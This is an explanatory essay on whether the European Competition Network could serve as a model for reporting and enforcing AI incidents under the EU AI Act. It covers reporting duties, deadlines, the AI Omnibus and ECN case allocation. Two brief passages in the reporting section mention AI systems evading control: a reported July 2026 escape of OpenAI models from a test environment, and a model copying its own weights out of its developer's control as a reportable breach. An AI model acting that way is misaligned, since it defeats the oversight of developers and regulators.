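# The European Competition Network as a model for reporting and enforcing AI incidents across EU member states

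## AI incidents and who must report them in the EU

The European Competition Network (ECN) is made up of the European Commission and the national competition authorities of the EU's member states, which have shared the enforcement of EU competition law since 2004. National authorities can apply that law in full, while the Commission coordinates the network and can take over a case. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar coordination problem because a system built in one member state can harm people in several others. Someone has to receive reports of incidents, decide who acts on them, and keep national authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same product. Whether the ECN is a good model for that work depends first on what AI companies must report, to whom and how fast.

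The duty to report comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Legislators amended it in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the AI Omnibus. The Act binds providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider's location makes no difference, so one in California that sells in the EU has the same duties as one in Lyon. The Act also binds deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work.

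Reporting duties apply to two groups of products. The first is high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses or products subject to the Act's strictest rules short of a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The second is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are very capable models that can do many kinds of tasks. Their providers have extra duties.

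National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and receive most reports about high-risk ones. Delays in setting up national authorities were among the reasons legislators gave for postponing part of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, and the Omnibus widened this role. Representatives of the member states sit on the AI Board, which advises on the Act and coordinates its application but does not supervise companies.

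### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it causes, even indirectly, any of these four kinds of harm:

- **Death or serious harm to a person's health.** Software misreads a scan, the doctor relies on it, and a patient with a treatable tumour goes home untreated.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** A system that balances loads on a power grid wrecks a substation that engineers need years to replace.
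- **A breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights.** A recruitment tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** A control system at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons a river.

The Act leaves important terms undefined, including "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents. Under the draft guidance, an incident causes harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have happened without it. Indirect causes count, such as a wrong credit score that leads a bank to refuse a loan. Harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use does not count.

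The third kind of harm is the hardest to define because the legislators did not qualify it with the word "serious". Read literally, the Act makes any breach of a fundamental-rights duty reportable. The Commission's draft narrows this to breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that call for no action. That limit is sensible, but it is the Commission's interpretation and does not appear in the Act. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own example of the single refused loan.

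A disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible to qualify. The draft's examples include contaminated water, lost civil registries and equipment that nobody can replace for years. A day-long blackout that left the grid intact would apparently not qualify, unless someone died or fell seriously ill as a result.

All four kinds also require actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, distinguishes an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which could cause harm. Providers of high-risk systems need not report hazards. If a nurse catches a system's error just in time to prevent a death, the provider does not have to report it to any authority.

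### High-risk systems: reports to national authorities

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. If the incident occurred in several states, the provider must report to the authority in each. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that does not know where the incident occurred reports to the authority of the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

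The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is generally due no later than 15 days after the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days if a person has died, and to 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A provider that does not yet know enough can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

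A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, shared interests such as public health in at least two member states besides the one where the breach began or the company is established. The term also covers the same operator committing the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. The draft adds that the breach must also be a serious incident. The shortest deadline in Article 73 therefore applies to cases that involve several authorities. These authorities have the least time to find out about each other, and Article 73 does not make any of them the lead.

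After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. If the harm concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it.

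Deployers often see the harm first. They must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within a further 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

Other EU laws already cover many of the same accidents, and in those cases Article 73 requires less reporting. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights must be reported under the AI Act. The misread scan in the list above is a serious incident by definition, but if the software is a medical device, its maker reports the injury under medical device law. The same restriction applies to providers of some other high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft applies it to energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure,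 and to much of finance. On that reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents would rarely apply, because the AI systems that run infrastructure would mostly be exempt from it. Under another part of the draft, however, an infrastructure incident that a provider has reported under EU cybersecurity law can also be a serious incident under the AI Act. The Commission promised to explain the overlap later.

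Article 73 does not cover AI built into cars and aircraft. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, on condition that the Commission add matching requirements, including on incident reports, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

### General-purpose models: reports to the AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) sets up the other channel, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". They must do this "without undue delay", which does not specify a number of days.

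The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise an initial report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights duties. These match the limits in Article 73. The Code adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to trace an accident back to its model has longer to report.

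The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's role in it, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company files a final report with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns it has noticed, which may include data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn of near misses that a national authority would not hear about under Article 73.

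The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has said that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this principle with the EU's rules on data breaches, where a notification does not automatically lead to a sanction, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

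The Act, which underlies the Code, defines a serious incident for AI systems in Article 3(49) but has no separate definition for models. This gap matters when a model does damage before any product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and the company disclosed the escape to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the escape, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

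### Which duties apply now

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies and the duty to report is formally in force.

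In practice, the duty to report under Article 73 seems to bind almost nobody. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk for now. The preamble to the Omnibus speaks of delaying "obligations", which gives some support to the opposing reading that Article 6 still works as a definition for the rest of the Act. Even on that reading, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date of December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. This limit covers every system on sale today. If a recruitment tool turned out in March 2027 to have rejected women in three countries, its provider would have a good case for sending no report under Article 73.

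This is an inference from several provisions, and a court could see it differently. If it is right, part of the gap will remain after the delay ends. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that stand-alone systems marketed before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only after a substantial modification. The preamble to the Omnibus adds that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities are the main exception, with a deadline of 2 August 2030. Reports under Article 73 will probably arrive slowly at first and mostly concern new products.

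The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55. For about the next year, the AI Office will be the only body receiving mandatory incident reports under the Act, and national authorities will have little chance to practise handling them.

The Omnibus also redirected some of the reports that would have gone to national authorities. Providers will in most cases report to the AI Office instead if they built the high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. The amended article does not require it to inform the state where the harm occurred. If a chatbot company with its EU base in Dublin harmed people in Portugal, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority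 but not the Portuguese one.

Companies and authorities still have no final guidance on Article 73. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Later that month, its Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The draft is also out of date, since it still treats machinery as subject to Article 73.

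The draft gives the least detail on what happens after a report reaches the Commission. It has detailed paragraphs on the duties of providers and deployers, but the part on the Commission's own role is a single unfinished line, "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The draft does not yet specify how an authority in one member state would learn in time of an incident in another, or which of them would then act.

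Competition authorities have had more than twenty years to work out answers to such questions, but for a different kind of case. A competition case usually begins with a suspicion. Officials gather evidence over months or years from companies that have strong reasons to resist, and they may then impose a fine. An AI incident report comes from the company itself within days, is often incomplete, and concerns a product that people may still be using. What can a network built for long investigations do with such an urgent report?

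## How the European Competition Network works

The ECN grew out of a system in which companies filed their own agreements with the Commission. That system failed partly because the Commission received too many filings, few of which mattered. Any network built around incident reports could have the same problem.

### From notification to shared enforcement

EU competition law rests on two prohibitions in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 forbids agreements that restrict competition, such as cartels, and Article 102 forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it "ultimately fosters competition" (European Commission, *Commission Staff Working Document*, 2026) and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. For example, an agreement between two carmakers to develop a cheaper battery might qualify.

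Under Regulation 17 of 1962, companies that wanted to benefit from this exception generally had to notify their agreement to the Commission, which alone could exempt it. The Commission soon received more notifications than its staff could handle, and the backlog in 1967 was 37,450 cases, according to its 1999 white paper on modernising the rules. The Commission exempted whole categories of common agreements and closed most other files with "comfort letters", in which officials wrote that they saw no reason to act. These letters did not bind national courts.

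The filings also revealed little, since companies don't notify the Commission of secret cartels. According to the white paper, in 35 years the Commission had prohibited only nine notified agreements that no one had complained about. National authorities and courts could apply the prohibition in Article 101 but not the exception, so a company facing a national case could stall it by notifying its agreement to the Commission. Ten more countries were about to join the EU, and their companies would have filed even more notifications.

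Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* dates the change to 1 May 2004, the day the ten new members joined. Since then, an agreement that meets the conditions of the exception has been lawful without anyone's approval. Companies and their lawyers judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, and risk a fine if they are wrong. National authorities and courts can apply all of Article 101, and the Commission has more time for serious cases.

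The legislators thus created the competition network while abolishing mass filings by companies, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act depends on such filings. Companies notified agreements to seek an exemption from the Commission, so they chose agreements they could defend. An AI provider, by contrast, must report harm that has already happened and gains no exemption by doing so. Even so, the Commission's fear that minor reports could overwhelm AI authorities has a precedent in its own history.

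### One cartel, step by step

The ECN consists of duties its members owe each other, a secure system for exchanging documents, and regular meetings. It has no staff of its own and takes no decisions. A hypothetical case shows how these duties work together.

Suppose three stairlift makers, based in Eindhoven, Ghent and Cologne, secretly agree on their prices in the Netherlands and Belgium. A sales manager in Eindhoven sends the companies' emails about the agreement to the Dutch competition authority.

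**Competence (Articles 3 and 5).** The Dutch authority can start work without asking permission. Under Article 5, it can order the companies to stop, take interim measures, accept binding promises from them (called commitments), and impose the fines available under Dutch law. The Belgian and German authorities have the same basic powers under their own laws, as does the Commission under EU law.

The cartel may affect trade between member states, so under Article 3 the Dutch authority must also apply Article 101 whenever it applies Dutch competition law to the case. This keeps an authority from avoiding the network by relying on national law alone. The authority also cannot use Dutch competition law to ban an agreement that Article 101 permits. A large exception allows stricter national rules on what a company does on its own, and this exception has become the main dispute in the current revision.

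A national authority also cannot clear a company for the whole EU. The Dutch authority can close a case if the evidence is weak, but the Court of Justice held in *Tele2 Polska* (2011) that only the Commission may formally declare that a company has complied with Article 102. Otherwise, one lenient or badly informed authority could block all the others.

Dutch officials plan an unannounced inspection in Eindhoven. Under Article 11(3) of the Regulation, they must inform the Commission in writing before this first formal investigative measure or without delay after it. The Regulation allows but does not require them to share the notice with other national authorities, and they do so routinely under the network's working rules. The notice is a short standard form that lists the product, the companies, the territories, the suspected infringement and the origin of the case.

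An authority's duty to notify the network begins when it takes a formal investigative step, so it can read leaked emails for weeks without giving notice (although the ECN also has an informal early warning system for new issues). The AI Act's duty to notify the Commission does not depend on such a step, so in principle it is faster. It is also narrower, because Article 73 names only the Commission as a recipient.

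**Inspections abroad (Article 22).** If evidence in a Dutch case is in Ghent, Dutch officials have no power to search an office there, but they can ask the Belgian authority to do it. The Belgian authority may decline. If it agrees, its officials carry out the inspection under Belgian law on behalf of the Dutch authority. When the Commission requests an inspection that it considers necessary, the national authority must carry it out.

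**Exchange of evidence (Article 12).** The Belgian authority can send everything it finds to the Dutch one, including business secrets, and the Dutch authority can use it as evidence. Before 2004, national secrecy rules often hindered such exchanges.

Under the Regulation, the recipient may use the material as evidence only to apply the EU competition rules, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. The recipient may also use it under national competition law if it applies that law in parallel in the same case and reaches the same outcome. If the search in Ghent turned up proof that the company had bribed a care home manager, the Dutch authority could not use it as evidence of bribery.

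Stricter limits protect individuals, because some member states punish only companies while others fine or even imprison managers. An authority can use exchanged material against a person if the sender's law provides for similar penalties. If it does not, the sender must have protected the person's rights of defence, when collecting the material, to the same level that the receiving authority's own rules require. In that case, the receiving authority cannot use the material to impose a prison sentence.

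**Parallel cases (Article 13).** A Belgian distributor now complains to the Belgian authority about the same cartel. The Belgian authority can suspend its own case or reject the complaint on the sole ground that the Dutch authority is dealing with the cartel. The Commission can reject a complaint on the same ground.

However, the Belgian authority is not required to stand back. Article 13 allows an authority to drop a valid complaint where national law might otherwise prevent it from doing so, but it does not forbid two authorities from pursuing the same companies for the same conduct.

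**The second notice (Article 11(4)).** Two years later, the Dutch authority is ready to order an end to the cartel and fine the three companies. At least 30 days before it adopts the decision, it must send the Commission a summary of the case and the draft decision, or another document that shows what it intends to do. The Commission can ask for more of the file and comment. It cannot veto the decision, but it can take over the case.

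This notice covers orders to end an infringement, decisions that accept commitments, and the rare decision to withdraw a general exemption from a particular agreement. It does not cover interim measures or decisions to drop a case. The Commission therefore has a month to react when an authority wants to go too far, but gets no such warning when an authority wants to do nothing. In AI enforcement, inaction could easily be the more common problem, particularly where the provider is a large local employer.

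**The takeover power (Article 11(6)).** If documents from Ghent showed early in the investigation that the companies had also fixed prices in France, Italy and Spain, the Commission could open its own proceedings. National authorities could then no longer apply the EU competition rules to the case. Because the Dutch authority would already be acting, the Commission would have to consult it before opening proceedings, but would not need its consent.

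In its *Toshiba* judgment of 2012, the Court of Justice held that the national authorities also lose the power to apply their own competition law to the cartel while the Commission's proceedings are open. After the Commission has decided, a national authority can act again, within the limits set by the decision and the ban on double punishment.

National authorities keep some influence over a case after the Commission takes it over. Before the Commission adopts its decision, it must consult an advisory committee of the authorities' representatives and take "the utmost account" of the committee's opinion, though it doesn't have to follow that opinion.

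**Consistent decisions (Article 16).** Once the Commission has ruled on the stairlift cartel, a national authority cannot adopt a decision that contradicts the ruling. Article 16 also binds national courts, which can ask the Commission for information or an opinion under Article 15.

The duty runs in only one direction. A Dutch decision does not bind the Belgian authority, which could look at the same emails and reach a different conclusion. National authorities diverged in this way over the price clauses that hotel booking sites imposed on hotels. Consistency between national authorities depends on persuasion and on the possibility that the Commission will step in.

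### Which authority takes the case

The Regulation gives several authorities competence over the stairlift cartel but contains no rule for choosing between them. The Commission supplied criteria in an April 2004 notice on cooperation within the network, usually called the Network Notice. The notice is not legislation, but the national authorities signed a statement that they would abide by it.

The authority that receives a complaint or opens a case usually keeps the case. Authorities consider reallocating it only if that authority doubts that it is well placed to act, or if another one thinks that it is well placed too. They should then settle the matter quickly, normally within two months of the first notice to the network. After that, the case should move only if the known facts change materially.

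Under the Notice, an authority is well placed if it meets all of these conditions:

- The conduct has substantial direct effects on competition in its territory, or the companies carry it out there, or it originates there.
- The authority can bring the whole infringement to an end and, where appropriate, punish it adequately.
- It can gather the necessary evidence, if need be with help from other authorities.

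A single authority is usually enough when the effects fall mainly in one country. If all three companies had fixed prices only for Dutch customers, the Dutch authority would be the obvious choice, even if there were evidence in Ghent and Cologne. One authority can also act alone in a case that affects two countries if its decision would end the whole infringement.

Two or three authorities can act in parallel when the conduct mainly affects their territories and one decision would not be enough to stop or punish it properly. The original stairlift cartel fits this description, so the Dutch and Belgian authorities would each run a case. They could name one of themselves as lead authority to coordinate the inspections, but each would still be responsible for its own proceedings and decision.

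The Commission is particularly well placed to handle a case when the effects reach more than three member states. The stairlift cartel affects five once France, Italy and Spain are added. The Commission is also particularly well placed when a case is closely tied to other EU rules it enforces, or when a new type of problem calls for an EU-wide precedent.

Because these are criteria for sharing out work, the Notice gives companies no right to have a particular authority deal with their case. The Ghent company cannot insist on the Belgian authority in the hope of a smaller fine. Nor can a complainant insist on the Commission, as the General Court confirmed in *Si.mobil* (2014). The Commission had rejected a telecoms company's complaint because the Slovenian authority was dealing with the matter, and the Court held that the Commission did not have to show that the Slovenian authority was better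 placed. This avoids a great deal of litigation over which authority should take a case, but it gives those most affected little say in the choice.

Once the two months have passed, the Commission should normally use its takeover power only in five situations: the authorities are planning conflicting decisions; an authority is planning a decision that plainly contradicts settled case law; an authority is dragging out its proceedings; the EU needs a Commission decision to develop its competition policy, especially if the same problem comes up in several countries; or the authorities concerned do not object.

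If these criteria were applied to AI unchanged, a great many cases would go to the Commission. A cartel has effects where the companies fixed prices, and investigators can usually identify those places. An AI system that reads scans, however, might be on sale in twelve member states and have injured one patient, in Porto. The case would go to the Portuguese authority if the network counted injuries, but to the Commission if it counted the countries where the same faulty software is in use. An AI version of the Notice would have to specify which to count.

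### What the ECN+ Directive added

Under Regulation 1/2003, the national authorities applied the same law, but member states decided almost everything else, including who appointed each authority's head, how much money the authority had, what it could search and how heavily it could fine. An authority could therefore be responsible for a cross-border case without the means to handle it. When the Commission proposed a remedy in 2017, it reported that some authorities could not properly search phones and laptops, and that some had trouble imposing effective fines.

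In the best-known example, the German competition authority fined sausage makers for price fixing in 2014. Some then restructured so that the companies liable for the fines ceased to exist, and the authority had to drop a fine of about €128 million against two companies in one corporate group. Germany changed its law in 2017, but a similar gap in another country's law could still have weakened a case that the rest of the network had left to that country.

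The ECN+ Directive sets minimum standards for national competition authorities. The EU adopted it in December 2018, and member states had to write it into national law by February 2021. To protect the authorities' independence, their decision-makers and staff may not take instructions from the government or anyone else when they apply the EU competition rules, and the government may not dismiss decision-makers for doing their job properly. Governments can still issue general policy rules that do not concern individual cases. Each authority must also have enough qualified staff, money and equipment, but the Directive gives no figures, so a government and its authority can disagree about what is enough.

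The Directive is more precise about powers. Authorities must be able to search business premises and, with a court's permission, private homes. They must be able to see any data the company can access, on any device, demand information and summon people to interviews. The maximum fine must be at least 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Authorities must also be able to fine parent companies and successors, which addresses the problem of companies escaping fines by restructuring, as some sausage makers did.

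Several provisions fix problems in how authorities work together. In the stairlift case, Dutch officials can now attend the search in Ghent and take an active part in it under Belgian supervision. If the Dutch authority cannot collect a fine at home, it can ask the Belgian authority to collect it. If the Belgian authority suspends its own case while the Dutch one proceeds, the time limit for imposing a Belgian fine stops running. Previously, an authority that suspended its case under Article 13 risked running out of time to pursue it.

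The Directive also changed leniency, the practice of sparing or reducing the fine of a cartel member that confesses. A confession to one authority does not count with the others, so a company used to need full applications in several countries to protect itself. A company that applies to the Commission about a cartel in more than three member states can now keep its place in the queue at national authorities by sending them a short summary.

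The Directive requires every authority to have the power to order interim measures on its own initiative in urgent cases where competition faces serious and irreparable harm. The authority informs the network after imposing them. An authority must also inform the Commission when it closes a case it had notified. These notices partly fill the gap left by Article 11(4), but they arrive after the authority has acted.

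The network had operated for almost fifteen years before these standards were adopted, and the European Parliament's *Competition policy* (2026) still calls on member states to implement the Directive fully and consistently. The AI Act's national authorities are at an earlier stage, and some governments were late in setting them up. If competition law is a guide, common rules will not make these authorities equally capable. An AI network would need something like the ECN+ Directive near the start, especially if one country's authority were to act for the others.

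### What the 2024 evaluation found

In September 2024 the Commission published an evaluation of the Regulation's first twenty years, in which it counted more than 1,650 decisions under the EU competition rules. National authorities made more than 85% of them. The Commission made 225 decisions between May 2004 and August 2024 and imposed fines of over €42 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

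These figures leave little doubt that national authorities became active enforcers of EU law. Relying on them was a risk in 2004, because many had little experience enforcing it. The figures are less informative about whether national authorities or the Commission did the more demanding work, because a fine on a local bakers' association and a Commission case against a global technology company each count as one decision.

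The network's total comes to about 80 decisions a year, or between two and three for the average national authority. There are more investigations than decisions, because many end without one, but the network still handles a small number of large cases. An AI incident system could receive far more reports, most of them minor, and would have to sort them before opening any cases. The ECN's record offers little evidence on how to do this.

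The Commission hired a team led by lawyers at Deloitte to provide independent evidence in the *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024). The study drew on more than 250 interviews with external lawyers and in-house counsel, on desk research, and on data from the Commission, national authorities and countries outside the EU. The national authorities gave their views in an internal ECN survey.

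Steppe and colleagues could measure how long the Commission's proceedings took and how often authorities used each power, but they relied on interviews to assess case allocation and cooperation. Lawyers know what it is like to defend a client against two authorities at once, but they do not see the messages in which those authorities decided who would act. Officials see those messages, but they were judging their own network. Neither group can show how the same cases would have gone under a central authority, which is the comparison that matters most for AI.

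With that limit in mind, the verdict was favourable. In May 2026 the European Commission's staff summarised it as finding that the ECN had been "pivotal" to applying the rules uniformly and effectively, but that its members should avoid unnecessary parallel investigations and better coordinate EU and national competition law. One would expect this weakness, because Article 13 allows an authority to leave a case to another authority but does not require it to.

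The evaluation was more critical of the Commission's own procedures. The Commission's powers to demand information and inspect premises date from a "paper world" with much less data. Interim measures, which are meant for urgent cases, require so much procedure that the Commission still finds them cumbersome after twenty years. This weakens the case for using the ECN as a model for AI incidents, where market surveillance authorities have only seven days to act.

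### The pending revision

The Commission began to revise Regulation 1/2003 on 10 July 2025. In its call for evidence, it described the experience with parallel enforcement as overwhelmingly positive and looked for improvements within the existing design (European Commission, 2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) concluded that the options would not fundamentally change the present rules in most respects.

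The main issue for the network is the exception in Article 3 that allows stricter national rules on what a single company does. Some countries punish firms for exploiting dependent business partners even when the firms do not dominate a market. An authority that applies only such a national rule is not acting under the EU competition rules, so it does not have to notify the Commission. Two countries can therefore treat the same sales terms differently, and the network has no formal way to detect this.

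The Commission consulted on two remedies. It could limit the stricter national rules, or keep them and extend the coordination duties to them. Bonini reported in *Competition* (2026) that in February 2026 Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, was still weighing tighter harmonisation against more coordination in the ECN, and that an analysis of the options would last until September.

National authorities resist the first remedy. According to Comte (2025), in *EU countries defend power to hit abusive companies that don't dominate market*, those in France, Germany and Austria in particular call the power indispensable, though they have not used it much in recent years. Authorities are divided on the second remedy. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a set of slides for the member states, notes that many would welcome more coordination, but not if it reduces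 efficiency and speed. Their caution is understandable, because every extra notice takes staff time and gives the Commission another chance to intervene.

An AI network could have the same gap, and a worse one. Authorities will handle much of the harm from AI under laws other than the AI Act, such as those on medical devices or finance. If the duty to share information applied only to cases under the AI Act, a faulty system could harm patients in one country and bank customers in another without either authority learning of the other's case. The competition authorities' dispute suggests that defining the network's scope broadly at the start is easier than widening it once members are used to acting alone.

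The timetable in the slides included a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consultation of the European Parliament until mid-2027, and adoption by the Council in 2027 or 2028. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) still described the review as under way. The Commission appears not to have published a proposal by early December 2026, so the timetable has probably slipped, and nobody outside the Commission can yet know how the new text will affect the network.

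In its resolution of 7 July 2026, the European Parliament went much further than the Commission's consultation, calling for a "fully integrated form of cooperation" in the ECN, with joint investigations, joint decisions and a clear allocation of competences. At present, two authorities can coordinate every step of a case but must still adopt separate decisions. Parliament also asked the Commission to assess the merits of a dedicated European competition authority and what it would mean for the ECN.

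The vote was 501 to 61, with 95 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Competition policy* summary. It has little legal weight because the treaty article behind Regulation 1/2003 leaves the decision to the Council, which only has to consult Parliament. The governments in the Council would therefore have to agree to any transfer of power away from their own authorities.

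## The case for a network of national authorities

The same AI system can cause harm in one country but not in another. Suppose that in 2028 a company in Tallinn launches software that marks school-leaving exams, and schools in Portugal, Spain and Italy buy it. In Portugal, pupils from Brazilian families get lower marks than they should, partly because the software treats "fato", the Brazilian spelling of the word for "fact", as a mistake. In Portugal, "fato" means a suit. Software that marks exams is high-risk under the AI Act, and if thousands of pupils lose marks because of their origin, the company probably has to report a serious incident.

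An official in Lisbon can more easily read the essays, visit a school, and ask whether teachers checked the marks or the education ministry changed the software's settings. The answers help show whether the provider or the deployer was at fault, and few of them are in the company's files in Tallinn. In a cartel case, by contrast, the companies in the cartel hold most of the evidence. Local knowledge probably matters more for AI incidents than for the ECN's usual work.

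Location matters less for finding the flaw in the software. To learn whether Spanish and Italian pupils lost marks in similar ways, investigators need the training data, the test results and people who understand both. An authority in Lisbon has no advantage here over one in Tallinn or Brussels.

National bodies also know their sectors. The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that no single authority can supervise all AI, because AI is entering every regulated activity. A financial supervisor that already checks how banks lend can hardly ignore the software that decides on loans, and the Act makes it responsible for supervising that software too. CMS would still find a single regulator easier, and it expects the authorities to interpret the Act differently for at least the first few years.

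A network can also handle more cases. National authorities made most of the ECN's decisions, and the Commission could not have made them all alone. The Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Those staff evaluate the most capable models, not exam software, but a team of that size could not also visit schools in three countries.

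Finally, if one authority fails to act, another still can. The Estonian authority might be slow to pursue a successful local company. Under the AI Act, each authority can act against a high-risk system on its own market, so the Portuguese or Spanish authority could open a case without waiting for the Estonian one. If a sole central enforcer decided to do nothing, no other authority could step in. The drawback of a network is that three authorities might each ask the company for the same test results.

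### Who holds this view

Governments have expressed it mostly through how they organise supervision. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps the authorities of the 27 member states and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About two thirds of these countries, including France, Ireland, Italy and Sweden, spread supervision across existing bodies such as data protection agencies and financial supervisors. In Ireland, a new national AI Office, separate from the Commission's office of the same name, will coordinate the work. The government appointed the office's chairwoman and board in August 2026 (*Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, The Irish Times, 2026).

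This support is weaker than it looks, because a government that divides the work among its own regulators has decided only how to organise supervision at home. It may still be happy for the Commission to handle large cross-border cases. The governments in the Council also approved the Omnibus, which moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office.

The Commission supports part of the argument. Its page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals essential to enforcement and cross-border cooperation essential to consistency. A parent in Porto is more likely to complain to a Portuguese office, in Portuguese, than to Brussels. But the Commission's support is limited, since it also proposed the Omnibus's transfer of powers to itself.

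*The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, examines how all 27 member states implemented the AI Act and three other digital laws. It concludes that enforcement drifts back to the national level whichever model the EU chooses, because national governments still decide which bodies get which powers and how hard they try. If that is right, even people who would prefer central enforcement have reason to build a network, since national authorities will end up with much of the work anyway. The paper doesn't draw that conclusion itself, and it criticises the present structure for rewarding fragmentation and notes that some states give powers to authorities with little connection to the subject.

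*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026), a work of competition scholarship, supports the same view. It maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

None of these governments, officials or scholars appears to have proposed copying the ECN for AI incidents. The case for doing so combines their reasons for national supervision with the competition authorities' record of working together.

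### The network the AI Act already has

The AI Act already contains several parts of a network. The most visible is the AI Board, for which the AI Office provides the secretariat. Marcelin notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, that the Board's tasks are limited to advice and coordination. The Board can't assign the exam case to Portugal, order Estonia to investigate, or settle a dispute between the two.

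The Board's membership also differs from the ECN's. The ECN's members are the competition authorities, so the people who attend its meetings also run the cases. The Board's members represent states, and Pinto notes in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) that each must have the power to coordinate the authorities in their own country. A representative may therefore come from a ministry that has never investigated an AI system.

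A closer match is the Board's standing sub-group for market surveillance authorities, where national enforcers can compare cases and coordinate their work. It also serves as the "administrative cooperation group" that EU product law provides for authorities in each field. In July 2025 the AI Office asked governments to nominate the sub-group's members by mid-September, in a letter headed *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups*. Most governments had not yet decided which authorities would enforce the Act, so the group began work before many of the authorities it was meant to connect had a formal role.

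The European Commission lists ten meetings of the full Board between September 2024 and November 2026, six weeks to nearly four months apart. An authority has seven days to act on an incident report, so any coordination in that time must happen in the sub-group or directly between authorities. The Board can discuss the incident afterwards.

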